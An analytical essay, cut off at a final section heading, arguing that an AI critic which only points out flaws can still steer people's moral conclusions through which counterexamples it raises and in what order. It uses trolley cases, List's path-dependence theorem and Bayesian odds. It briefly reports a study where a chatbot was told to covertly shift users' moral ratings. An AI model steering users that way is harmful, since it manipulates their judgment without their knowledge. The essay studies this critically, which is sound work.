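# Selective critique: how an AI that only finds flaws can influence people's moral views

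## Counterexamples, inconsistencies and the choices a critic makes

Selective critique is criticism that makes sound points but covers only some of the flaws. This becomes a practical worry when people use AI systems to think about ethics. One proposal for doing this safely is to have the AI act as a critic, which points out flaws in a person's moral views without recommending a view, rather than as an adviser, which says which view or action is best. The critic still chooses which flaws to point out, although its role looks modest because the person can check each flaw and draws the conclusion alone.

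Suppose a person holds four moral beliefs. Two are principles, or general moral claims: "always act to save the most lives" (S) and "never kill an innocent person" (K). The other two are case judgments, each a verdict on a single situation: that it is wrong to kill one patient for organs that would save five others, and that it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one.

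Both situations come from moral philosophy. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) describes a surgeon with five dying patients: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up and declines to die so that his organs can save them. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate. In the trolley case, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track where one workman stands. Thomson judged that the passer-by may throw it, but this verdict was less firm than the one about the surgeon. In an earlier version by the philosopher Philippa Foot, the driver turns the trolley, and everybody Thomson asked said that the driver may do so. Thomson granted that some people feel more discomfort when a bystander does it.

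A counterexample is a case where the person rejects what a principle implies. The organ case is a counterexample to S, because operating saves the most lives but the person thinks it is wrong. The trolley case is a counterexample to K, because whoever throws the switch kills the workman.

Suppose one critic raises only the organ case, and the listener responds by giving up S. Another critic, talking to someone with the same four beliefs, raises only the trolley case, and that listener gives up K. Neither critic has said anything false, but the first listener now has K as their only principle and the second has S, so they will disagree on the next hard question. If they are asked whether an air force may shoot down a hijacked airliner before it hits a full stadium, the first has a reason to say no and the second has a reason to say yes.

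### Ways out of an inconsistency

An inconsistency is a set of beliefs that cannot all be true. Given the facts of the two cases, exactly three pairs among the four beliefs are inconsistent. S conflicts with the organ judgment, and K conflicts with the trolley judgment. S and K also conflict with each other, since in both cases the only way to save the most lives is to kill an innocent person.

A resolution ends an inconsistency by dropping or changing one of the beliefs in it. Dropping a single belief doesn't make the whole set consistent. Without S, K still clashes with the trolley case, and without K, S still clashes with the organ case. Someone who only drops beliefs, and drops no more than necessary, can end up with one of three sets of beliefs.

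| Beliefs kept | Beliefs given up | Resulting outlook |
|---|---|---|
| K and the organ judgment | S and the trolley judgment | Killing an innocent person is wrong even when it saves more people |
| S and the trolley judgment | K and the organ judgment | The number of lives saved decides, and the surgeon should operate |
| Both case judgments | Both principles | Two verdicts, and no principle yet that explains them |

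All three are consistent, and the first two contradict each other about whether to kill the patient.

People can also change a belief instead of deleting it, or argue that their beliefs never conflicted. Thomson discussed the principle "killing five is worse than killing one". Suppose the surgeon's five patients are dying because the surgeon carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If they die, the surgeon will have killed five people, so the principle seems to favour killing the young man instead. One could reply that the principle does imply this and is therefore false. Thomson preferred to say that the principle is true and does not imply it, because a ranking of acts from better to worse does not by itself settle what a person may do.

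A critic who wants to keep going can usually find a counterexample to a repaired principle too. Someone in the third row of the table might try "never use a person as a mere means to save others". Thomson considered a test for this, which asks whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just beforehand. The surgeon could not and the bystander could, which fits both verdicts. Thomson then changed the bystander's case so that the side track loops back to the main line and the lone workman is heavy enough to stop the trolley. The bystander now needs the workman's body in the way, just as the surgeon needs the young man's organs, but Thomson still thought that turning the trolley was permissible.

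Thomson later took the way out in the table's first row for the trolley case, giving up the judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman. She had used that judgment in 1985 to refute Foot's principle that "killing one is worse than letting five die". According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, her later argument gives the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto themselves, which would be admirable but is not morally required. A bystander who turns it onto the workman instead is unacceptably forcing someone else to make the sacrifice. If that is unacceptable with three options, it seems unacceptable with two. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a journal article, argues that her change of mind was a mistake and notes that "no solution is uncontroversial". Her reversal shows that a counterexample depends on a judgment about a case, which even an expert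 may abandon decades later.

### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit. John Rawls proposed seeking this state as a method for ethics, and Norman Daniels developed the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The person starts from considered judgments, the ones they make when well informed, calm and without a personal stake, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person must revise the principle or "bite the bullet", which means keeping an attractive principle and giving up the judgment that counted against it.

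*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, reduces the method to a short recipe. When elements conflict, the person must revise one of them and is left to decide which.

In the narrow form of the method, a person makes their existing judgments more consistent. Rawls and Daniels favoured the wide form, in which the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories in fields such as psychology and economics. Ideally the person would consider every principle their judgments might plausibly fit and every relevant argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

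If nobody can consider all the arguments, then every critic, human or AI, covers only some of them. An objection to a critic therefore has to rest on how it selects arguments and what the person hearing the criticism knows about the selection, not on selectivity alone.

### What the critic decides

A critic of the four beliefs has to choose which principle to attack, which inconsistencies to raise and in what order, and which resolutions to mention.

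The outcome in the running example depends mostly on which principle the AI chooses to criticize. The effect of that choice also depends on which objections are already in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists many thought experiments against the principle of utility, which says roughly that we should produce the most well-being. One is the experience machine, a device that would give a person pleasant illusions for life. An AI that drew on published philosophy without correcting for the uneven supply of objections would probably attack each principle about as often as philosophers have, and the frequency of those attacks is a poor guide to how flawed the principle is.

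Even after settling on a principle to attack, the critic can choose which clash to point out. S is in two of the three clashing pairs. If the critic sets S against K, the person might give up either principle. If the critic sets S against the organ case, the person will probably give up S, because everybody Thomson asked shared the verdict in that case. Ordinary moral views contain many clashes that a critic could use. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* has the person first discard judgments that rest on bad information or self-interest, but *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* points out that this filter often leaves "many mutually contradictory judgments in place".

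The order in which a critic raises counterexamples can affect where a person ends up, even if all of them are eventually raised. Order makes no difference here if the person always responds to a counterexample by dropping the principle, since both principles go whichever case comes first. But suppose the person is willing to lose one principle and not their last. If the organ case comes first, they drop S, and when they reach the trolley case they keep K and give up the trolley judgment. If the trolley case comes first, they drop K, keep S and decide that the surgeon should operate. The same two true points, from the same starting beliefs, lead to the first row of the table in one conversation and the second row in the other. Rawls conceded something similar when he wrote that the "course of reflection itself" may affect where a person ends up. Stopping early is also a choice about order,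 since a flaw that never comes up has in effect been put last.

A critic also chooses whether to mention possible responses to a counterexample. After the organ case, it can stop at "so S cannot be right as it stands". It can also add that some people accept the verdict and keep S, others restrict S to cases where nobody's body is used as a tool, and others deny that S was ever meant to settle what a surgeon may do. A person who hears about only the first of these responses may never think of the others. A critic that lists responses has started to do some of an adviser's work, even if it doesn't rank them.

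### Why flaw-finding appeals

Ethics, unlike arithmetic, has no agreed set of right answers for checking an AI's help. In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai, who writes on philosophy and AI safety, doubts that anyone knows how to specify a ground truth for philosophy. An AI adviser needs some view about which answers are right, but an AI that only criticizes seems able to do without one.

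One way to work without an answer key is to let users supply their own principles and have the AI recommend how to live up to them. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a paper on AI moral assistants, grants that this avoids having to choose between conflicting moral systems, but warns that the assistant may become an echo chamber for the user's views. The paper also raises the case of a user whose principles are inadmissible. Flaw-finding looks like an improvement because it also starts from what the user believes but challenges those beliefs. Proposals for a Socratic assistant, an AI that questions people instead of telling them what to think, share the hope that an AI can start from users' beliefs without merely echoing them.

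The other attraction is that a flaw may be easier to check than a moral theory. To check the organ case, the person has to ask whether they really hold S, whether S requires the surgeon to operate, and whether they still think operating is wrong. None of that requires knowing which moral theory is true. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses a similar approach to test language models. Its logic-based method looks for contradictions in a model's moral reasoning within one school of thought at a time, so nobody has to choose first between, say, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The rate of inconsistency ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. The method is encouraging, but the higher rates are a concern because models of this kind are the candidates for the critic's job.

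Writers disagree about how far the advantage extends. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog says that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. Wei Dai takes the opposite view in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, saying that anyone can see when an AI has drawn a hand badly, but it is not easy to recognise how well someone is solving a philosophical problem.

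Both can be right about different things. A single counterexample is about as small as a piece of philosophy gets, so the optimistic view is plausible there. Whether a set of criticisms gives a fair picture of someone's moral outlook is a judgment about overall quality, and Wei Dai's doubt fully applies to it. Checking the organ case shows a person that S has a problem, but not whether K has one just as bad.

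Removing flaws from someone's moral views also doesn't amount to discovering a moral truth. Two of the outlooks in the table give opposite answers about the surgeon, so at least one of them is wrong there, yet both pass a consistency check. Daniels calls consistency a weak requirement in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, because in equilibrium some beliefs must also support or explain others. Even beliefs that meet this stronger requirement may not be true. Bentham's Bulldog allows that careful reasoning might only make a person's beliefs more coherent while their wrong starting points survive. The current encyclopedia entry discusses the extreme case of someone with an unshakable commitment to killing at random, who might follow the method and still hold that commitment at the end.

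### Influence and steering

A good critic influences people, and criticism serves its purpose when someone gives up S because the organ case persuaded them. Steering is a narrower kind of influence, in which the critic moves a person toward a particular view through choices the person doesn't see or hasn't agreed to. If a person asks for the best objection to S and gets the organ case, the critic has influenced them without steering them, because they chose the target. If they instead ask what is wrong with their moral views in general, get only the organ case, and take it for the whole list, the critic has chosen the target without their knowledge, even though its answer could be identical in both cases.

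This definition doesn't require intent. Some steering is deliberate, as in the experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), where a supposedly neutral chatbot was told to push people's ratings in an unstated direction through questions and comparisons. But a critic can also steer without anyone planning it, if it attacks S more often only because S was attacked more often in its training text. A related word, "directive", describes anything that tends to lead a person to a particular conclusion, even if nobody states that conclusion, so a critic can be directive without recommending anything.

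OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, describes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" while helping them make their own best decisions. The company rewrote the document in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among the values behind the new version. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it must not replace the user's judgment with its own. On a natural reading, a critic that raises only the organ case and a critic that raises only the trolley case both comply, because each points out something the user had overlooked and leaves the decision to the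 user.

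## The view that finding flaws leaves the conclusion to the person

Someone who hears the organ case and gives up S has made that decision alone. This is the main attraction of a critic for several philosophers who work on moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better. They prefer an AI that questions people to one that tells them what to do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019), Lara and Deckers proposed such an assistant and wanted the user to keep "the first and the final word". Jon Rueda, then a doctoral student in moral philosophy and a supporter of the idea, said in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that the assistant "won't tell you what is good or wrong" but will show you the weak points in your arguments.

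### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers contrasted their proposal with two others. In one, "exhaustive" enhancement, the machine makes the moral decisions and people obey it. Lara and Deckers objected that people don't agree on which ethical theory to build in, that a fixed theory would end moral progress, and that people who only obey no longer exercise moral judgment.

In "auxiliary" enhancement, the user supplies the values and the machine works out what to do. One version has the user rank values from a list. Another lets the user pick a ready-made adviser, such as one designed by Catholic experts. Lara and Deckers thought this still left the user too passive. The user can accept or reject the advice without understanding how it follows from their values, and nothing leads the machine to question those values. An adviser given only S would advise that the surgeon should operate,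 and would not treat that result as a reason to doubt S. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, sorts proposals into substitutive, value-driven and value-open ones. This looks like much the same division, with the Socratic assistant in the value-open group.

The Socratic assistant starts from the user's own answer to a moral problem and tests it with questions. Suppose the user says that the bystander may turn the trolley because it saves the most lives. The assistant asks whether that is their final reason, and then whether they would say the same about the surgeon. If they would not, it asks whether they realise that the two positions conflict. Lara and Deckers list similar sample questions, and others about what a word means or whether a claim has any scientific basis. The assistant could also use sensors to warn users that they are too tired, hungry or hot to think well. Once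 a user has decided, it could suggest how to carry out the decision, which is close to advising. Lara and Deckers compare the assistant to Socrates, whom Plato described as a midwife who helps other people give birth to their own knowledge.

### Autonomy and neutrality

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, named the assistant SocrAI and gave a fuller account of why it should leave decisions to the person. Lara wants to increase "the individual's capacity to reflectively decide for themselves". People are autonomous in this sense, or self-determining, when they act on values they have thought about and recognise as their own, and have enough self-control to live by them. A drug that makes people kinder does not support this autonomy because it bypasses their reasoning, and an adviser that hands over finished conclusions does little more to support it. A dialogue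 can support it if the person does the deliberating.

Lara concedes that someone could rig a dialogue too, and that if a designer's value framework has heavily directed the process, the resulting values are not really the person's own. So SocrAI has to be neutral between substantive values, which would include S and K, and rely on procedural standards such as sound logic, clear concepts and respect for the facts. Lara adds "cognitive" empathy, the ability to work out how another person thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help them, and suggests training it with virtual reality.

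Several precautions protect this neutrality. The assistant should train only intellectual skills. It should not have a human or animal form, because people become attached to lifelike robots. Designers should also avoid affective computing, which here means having a machine mirror the user's emotions and attitudes to win their trust. The user should be able to pause the conversation at any point and ask where the assistant got its information and what authority the source has.

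These measures address emotional pull and bad information, but not omission. An assistant with no face or warmth, and with accurate references, could still raise the organ case every day and never mention the trolley. A user who asked for its source would learn that Thomson did describe the surgeon, but not that K also has a counterexample.

Lara even allows SocrAI to let an inaccuracy pass and follow the user's argument to the end, if it learns from experience that this makes users more precise. That is sensible teaching, but it means that neutrality, as Lara understands it, leaves the assistant free to decide which flaws to bring up and when.

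### Showing instead of telling

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend the Socratic assistant by distinguishing two ways of learning from someone. In their example, Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who then has to trust him, or he can point out of the window so that she sees for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" gives users moral advice to follow, while an "inspiration machine" gets them to see the point for themselves. Landes and colleagues think the Socratic assistant is the most promising model for an inspiration machine.

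One of their reasons is that trust can pass on knowledge without understanding. Someone who believes only on authority that stealing from a friend is wrong will struggle with new cases of theft. The other is that a listener can learn from a speaker who is ignorant or insincere. For example, Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with Rahij that the statistics in her latest paper are wrong. One day the joke makes her think back over a draft, and she finds a real mistake that Rahij knew nothing about.

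This seems to me the best point in the critic's favour, though I would put it more narrowly than they do.

A single counterexample is just as good whether the AI that raised it is wise, ignorant or malicious, whereas a verdict given without reasons is only as trustworthy as the adviser who gives it. But the AI's choice of that counterexample over others still depends on its knowledge and motives.

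In another of their examples, Rahij jokingly asks Sonja whether she ran the right statistical tests, and she laughs and forgets about it. When Billy, a colleague trained in statistics, asks the same question in the same words, she has good reason to go back and check. Landes and colleagues use the contrast to show that users will ignore an inspiration machine unless it has some standing with them. Sonja does the checking herself, but she relies on Billy to tell her where to look, and she could reasonably take his question as a sign that the tests are a likely weak spot.

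Users who respect an AI critic will probably reason in the same way. If it criticizes S but not K, they will suspect that S is the weaker principle. They are then trusting the critic's judgment, and an inspiration machine was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The effect may be stronger with a machine than with a person, since Lara expects people to find SocrAI's observations more reliable than a human teacher's.

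### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for the critic's role runs roughly like this:

1. Each flaw that the critic raises lies within the person's own beliefs.
2. The person can check the flaw without trusting the critic.
3. The person chooses the resolution.
4. So the critic supplies no values, and the conclusion is the person's own.

The premises hold up fairly well in the running example. The first premise is a little weaker in ordinary conversations, where a counterexample is often a case the person has never considered, so they form a verdict on the spot from the critic's description. The verdict is still theirs, but a different description might have led to a different one.

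The premises concern one flaw at a time, while the conclusion concerns the whole conversation, so the selection of flaws threatens the inference. The person's beliefs don't determine which of the clashes comes up, so something else must, perhaps the user's request, a random draw, a habit picked up in training or a designer's fondness for K. If the designer's fondness for K determines it, the critic has supplied a value, even though every flaw it raised was real and open to checking. If a random draw does, the critic has supplied no value but may still have settled the outcome. The order of the questions can also settle the outcome, and the philosopher Christian List has proved conditions under which it does.

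The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the choice of flaws either makes little difference to what people conclude or is under their control. Without that premise, the argument shows only that people draw the conclusion themselves, for reasons they accept, from a set of reasons that someone else put together.

### AI critics and human reviewers

Machine-learning researchers have had a similar hope for AI critics. Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters miss mistakes when the answers are hard to assess. An AI that points out flaws could help if checking a flaw is easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of stories and articles. Reviewers listed every criticism they could think of for a summary. Some worked alone, while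 others also saw eight criticisms written by a model.

Reviewers with help found about 50% more flaws. The researchers also needed to know whether the extra criticisms were valid, since a misleading criticism of a good summary can look like a sound criticism of a poor one. So they had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. The writers later judged whether reviewers had found that flaw and whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid.

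| Measure | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which reviewers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The results for the planted flaws support the idea that people can recognise a flaw they would not have found themselves. The share of valid criticisms barely changed, so the help did not make reviewers noticeably more gullible, though more than a quarter of the criticisms were invalid with or without it.

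The reviewers also adopted about as many of the model's criticisms as unaided reviewers found, and edited only 15% of those they adopted. Their ratings of the summaries fell too. If the model had criticised only one of two rival summaries, that summary's rating would presumably have fallen while the other's stayed the same, even if every criticism was valid. Saunders and colleagues did not test this, but it is the closest equivalent to criticising S but not K.

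Saunders and colleagues tested whether models could put into words the flaws they were able to detect. They compared choosing the better of two answers by the model's own estimate of whether each was flawed with choosing by how serious a human found the model's criticisms of each. For summaries, choosing by the model's estimate gave better answers, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The researchers concluded that models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express as criticism. For reading comprehension and addition, choosing by the criticisms worked better. Part of the gap for summaries may also arise because a model recognises the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, without having spotted any particular flaw.

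A critic's silence about K is therefore poor evidence that K is sound, even if nobody meant to protect K. The percentages are out of date, since they come from 2022 models that had learned by imitating human critics and still wrote less helpful criticisms than people did. AI models have become far more capable since.

Saunders and colleagues named as a limit that where people's preferences differ, every answer may be open to someone's criticism. This matters more for ethics than for summaries. Finding a flaw in someone's moral view is then little evidence of how it compares with the alternatives. They also saw an advantage in using a strong critic for subjective tasks, since each person could rank the criticisms they care about without having to find them all. The critic would have to provide a broad list for this to work.

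### Objections to the claim of neutrality

Lara answers the objection that if the assistant has no substantive values, it is hard to say that its users have improved morally. They may only have become better at arguing for whatever they like. SocrAI would then resemble Socrates less than it resembles the sophists, the professional teachers of rhetoric he argues against in Plato's dialogues. Lara replies that the procedural standards of consistency, precision and factual accuracy would rule out many of the most widely accepted moral positions. Several incompatible positions would survive, which Lara welcomes because autonomy needs real alternatives.

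The reply answers the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't show that finding flaws is neutral. All three rows of the table are consistent, so the standard doesn't favor any of them. The clash the assistant chooses to raise can therefore determine which one the person accepts.

Some of the procedural standards also carry values. Lara and Deckers acknowledge that "it is good to be consistent" is not a truth of logic, and that a computer would follow it only because someone programmed it to. Nearly everyone shares that value, so it does little harm. Their request for an ultimate criterion behind all of a user's judgments is more contentious. Someone who believes only S has an answer ready, while someone who keeps both case judgments without a principle to explain them will face the same awkward question every time. Lara and Deckers would also have the assistant point out when a user strays far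 from common sense, which puts pressure on anyone who concludes that the surgeon should operate. A defender can fairly say that these commitments are mild, openly stated, and far fewer than those of an adviser with a complete moral theory.

Gabriels and Volkman raise a broader challenge in *AI Moral Enhancement*. They argue that treating an AI as an oracle presumes that people already know many things they are still working out, and that this is a problem even for assistants that don't act as oracles. They instead propose several AI conversation partners, each with a viewpoint from a different wisdom tradition.

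Lara's discussion of nudges provides a more specific test. A nudge changes how a choice is presented and leaves the person free to choose otherwise. Lara notes that simply highlighting some information can be a nudge, because people tend to react to it in the same way. Raising the organ case is a nudge in this sense. Lara doesn't object to nudges that make people more reflective, and the organ case does that. But Lara also reports the view that influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's reason or works in a way that isn't obvious to them. The organ case doesn't bypass anyone's reason, but the decision to raise it and leave out the trolley case may not be obvious to them. By this test, a one-sided critic can make only honest arguments and still manipulate people through its choice of arguments, unless they know how it chose.

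Lara has two replies. One is that SocrAI teaches people how to find flaws. Someone who has learned from the organ case how counterexamples work can look for a counterexample to K, so the assistant's choices should matter less as the user's skill grows. A researcher could test Lara's prediction by checking whether people whose critic attacked only S get better at finding fault with K. The prediction is least convincing for someone who consults a chatbot once, or who has just adopted K and doesn't want to attack it.

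The other reply draws on Lara's remark that the assistant should neutrally present the widest possible range of ethical options that meet the procedural standards. A user who had just given up S would then see all three rows of the table, including the one that keeps S. That would remove most of the problem in this example. But most moral questions have many more than three defensible answers, so the assistant would still have to choose which ones to show.

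## The view that choosing which flaws to raise is already steering

A Socratic assistant leaves people in charge of their conclusions only if the choice of which flaws to raise makes little difference, or if the user controls it. The opposing view is that this choice makes a large difference and the critic controls it, so a critic can determine what someone concludes without recommending anything. Most of the support for this view is mathematical. Christian List, a philosopher who works on group decisions, proved when the order of connected questions can determine the answers. Basic probability theory covers the effect of flaws the critic never raises.

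### List's model

Two arguments can start from premises that a person readily accepts, use only valid steps, and still reach opposite conclusions. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2002) models how this happens.

The person in the model faces a set of propositions, some of which have logical consequences for others. For each one, even one they have never thought about, they have an initial disposition, which is the answer they would give if they considered it on its own. The propositions then come up one at a time, in an order that List calls a decision path.

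At each step, the person checks the new question against what they have already accepted. If that implies an answer, they give it, even if they would have said the opposite when asked the question on its own. Otherwise, they follow their disposition. List calls this rule priority to the past. Courts that follow precedent work roughly like this, as do governments that would lose credibility by breaking an earlier commitment and people who feel bound by what they agreed to five minutes ago.

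A person who follows the rule never accepts a contradiction, so their final views are consistent whatever the order. A critic that checked only for consistency would find nothing wrong with those views.

List's example is about compulsory national service. Someone is inclined to accept all five of these claims:

1. Young people should be free to choose their own life plans after school.
2. If they should be free to choose, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
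3. Compulsory national service reduces crime among young people.
4. If it reduces crime among young people, it is justifiable.
5. Compulsory national service is justifiable.

Suppose the claims come up in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4. The person accepts 1 and 2, which together imply that national service is not justifiable, so they reject 5 despite being inclined to accept it. They accept 3, since nothing so far bears on it. Accepting 4 would now commit them to the view that national service is justifiable, so they reject 4. They end up thinking that national service cuts crime but that this doesn't justify it.

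Now suppose the order is 3, 4, 5, 2, 1. The person accepts that national service cuts crime, that cutting crime would justify it, and that it is justifiable. They also accept that young people's freedom to choose would rule it out. When claim 1 comes up, they have to deny that young people should be free to choose.

The person had the same inclinations both times and made no mistake in logic. The order 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, which List doesn't discuss, is stranger. The person rejects 5 as before and then accepts 4. At 3 they have to conclude that national service does not reduce crime, although they have learned nothing about crime.

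### When order can decide the answer

By List's Theorem 1, one order leads the person to accept a given proposition in the set and another leads them to accept its negation if and only if their dispositions are inconsistent with respect to that proposition. This means they are inclined to accept one consistent set of claims that implies the proposition and another that implies its negation. In the example, claims 1 and 2 imply that national service is not justifiable, and claims 3 and 4 imply that it is.

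An AI can lead someone to a conclusion by first raising the claims that imply it. Because those claims are consistent, the person accepts them all without having to overrule any, and then has to accept the conclusion. Raising the opposing set first leads to the opposite conclusion. Conversely, anything a person accepts along a path follows from dispositions they have acted on by that point, and those dispositions are consistent with each other. So if two paths end in opposite answers, there must be two consistent sets of dispositions that imply those answers.

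This is a problem for the idea of a modest critic. To show someone that their beliefs about a question conflict, the critic has to find beliefs that support one answer and beliefs that support the opposite answer, which are the same two sets the proof uses. So wherever a critic has found an inconsistency, it can lead the person to either answer. Where the person's dispositions are consistent, no order of questions can lead them to contradictory answers.

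List similarly concluded that an agenda setter with enough information and computing power can work out the path to a preferred answer. The journal version of the paper (List 2004) includes vulnerability to "strategic agenda setting" among its main results. An AI that has found the conflict already has most of the information it needs to do this.

A critic could have this power without using it, for example by showing the person both sets of beliefs together and then stopping. The theorem also proves only that two such orders exist, and real conversations might never follow them.

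Order can still have a milder effect when someone's dispositions are consistent but incomplete. Suppose a person accepts K, the principle against killing an innocent person, and has no inclination either way about the surgeon who could save five patients by killing one. They form no view if the surgeon's case comes up first, but raising K first leads them to conclude that the surgeon may not operate, which most people would call teaching.

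The stronger effect can occur for every belief in the running example. Each of the four beliefs, including S, the principle of saving the most lives, conflicts with at least one other, so whether it is kept depends on the order in which the beliefs come up. There are 24 possible orders, and under priority to the past they lead to the same three outlooks as before.

| How the conversation goes | Beliefs kept | Number of orders |
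|---|---|---|
| K comes first, or the organ judgment comes first and K comes before the trolley judgment | K and the organ judgment | 9 |
| S comes first, or the trolley judgment comes first and S comes before the organ judgment | S and the trolley judgment | 9 |
| One case judgment comes first, and the other comes before the principle that could survive alongside the first | Both case judgments | 6 |

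A critic that asked the questions in random order would have no agenda, but it would still lead people to outlooks they might not have reached if the order had been different. It would also lead fewer of them to the outlook with no principles.

An individual can avoid this influence by becoming consistent, as List points out, though a consistent person would have little need for a critic. Avoiding it is harder for groups. In another of List's examples, three members of a government each want a different two of three spending increases and no tax rise. Each member is consistent, because two increases need no new taxes. But each increase has majority support, and all three together require new taxes. If the tax question comes up first, the government rules out a tax rise and then has to reject the last increase. If it comes up last, the government raises taxes, which every member opposed. An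 AI critic advising an ethics committee could have this kind of influence even if every member's views were consistent.

### People who change their minds

Priority to the past is a strict rule, and people often break it. Someone who has agreed to S and then hears about the surgeon may take S back. Philosophers usually expect this, since a counterexample is meant to overturn a principle the listener has already accepted.

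List mentions an alternative rule, priority to the present, under which the person accepts their disposition on the newest claim and revises earlier answers to fit. This doesn't reduce the critic's influence. In the running example, a principle now survives if it comes up last, so a critic who wanted to protect S would raise it last instead of first. The critic therefore has to know which rule the listener follows, because a wrong guess would push the listener away from the view the critic intended.

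The order in which points are raised makes no difference to some listeners, such as someone who always gives up the principle when a case contradicts it. More generally, anyone who ranks their beliefs by how firmly they hold them, and always keeps the firmer belief when two conflict, will reach the same result in any order. List's model allows for this, because a decision path can represent the weight of the propositions instead of when they come up. This seems to be the best defence an individual has, but it requires a ranking that existed before the conversation and doesn't change during it. Thomson's change of mind about the bystander suggests that even experts' rankings change.

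A computer model gives some idea of what happens when principles can change in response to new cases. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated groups of ten agents who each started with a principle and met cases one at a time. Some cases came with an intuition, and when it clashed with the principle, an agent could suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how strictly it applied the principle.

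Agents who started with the same principle and the same intuitions could still end up with different principles. They diverged more when they met the cases in different orders, and also when more of the cases came with intuitions, since each clash between principle and intuition was another chance to diverge. They agreed most when they had almost everything in common, including the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simplifications guarantee that each agent ends up with a principle that fits its own verdicts, so the disagreement doesn't come from agents who hadn't finished revising. One simplification is that agents never reopen a case they have judged, so the simulation leaves out people who keep their principle and change their verdict on a case such as the surgeon's.

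Suspending judgment also protects against the effects of order, but a person in the running example who withheld judgment on everything in dispute would have no view on any of the four beliefs. List found much the same trade-off for groups. A group that accepts only what all its members accept avoids path-dependence, but it may never decide anything.

A critic can also influence the answer through wording, without controlling the order of the questions. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, applied the model to framing effects, where people decide differently depending on how the same problem is presented. They proposed that a framing effect occurs when the presentation changes the order in which a person considers the relevant propositions, and that order changes the answer. If the question is whether the surgeon may operate, a description that begins with five dying patients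 will probably bring S to mind first, while one that begins with a healthy young man in for a check-up will probably bring K to mind first. A critic could therefore go through all the beliefs in a fixed, published order and still influence which one the person thinks of first. Only experiments can show whether, and how often, wording has this effect on real people.

### Hearing about only one side's flaws

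List's model also treats belief as all or nothing. In a note, List says this is more plausible for normative claims than for factual ones, and that the model could be extended to degrees of belief. That extension would help with the order in which the person had to deny that national service reduces crime, because a sensible person would just become a little less sure of several of the claims.

Degrees of belief can remove the problem of the order in which flaws are raised. The standard way to revise them is Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) describes a form of the rule in which a person multiplies their odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so the order of the flaws doesn't either, as long as the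 person hears all of them and weighs each one the same way whenever it comes.

Omitting flaws is different. Suppose exactly one of two moral theories, A and B, is correct, and a person starts with no preference between them. Each theory has two flaws, and each flaw is three times as likely to turn up if the theory is wrong as if it is right. One flaw therefore counts 3 to 1 against the theory that has it. Assuming the flaws are independent, two count 9 to 1.

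| Flaws heard so far | Odds of A to B | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One of A's | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Both of A's | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Both of A's and one of B's | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| All four | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A critic who raises only A's flaws leaves the person 10% confident in A, while one who raises only B's flaws leaves them 90% confident in A. All four flaws are real, and a person who heard about all of them would be as confident in A as they were at the start.

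The figures depend on the assumptions. If both theories could be wrong, the odds between A and B would stay the same but the percentages would change. If both counterexamples to A rested on the same intuition, they would count for less than 9 to 1. Nobody has real numbers for moral theories. But the gap between one-sided and complete criticism doesn't depend on the particular numbers, and it grows with every flaw the critic leaves out.

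The same thing happens outside ethics, wherever interested parties choose which evidence to show. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, note that a litigant or campaigner can disclose only true observations and still leave a misleading record. The audience in their model averages whatever it sees without allowing for selection. Real audiences are less naive, but Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people were still not sceptical enough.

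### Discounting a critic who takes sides

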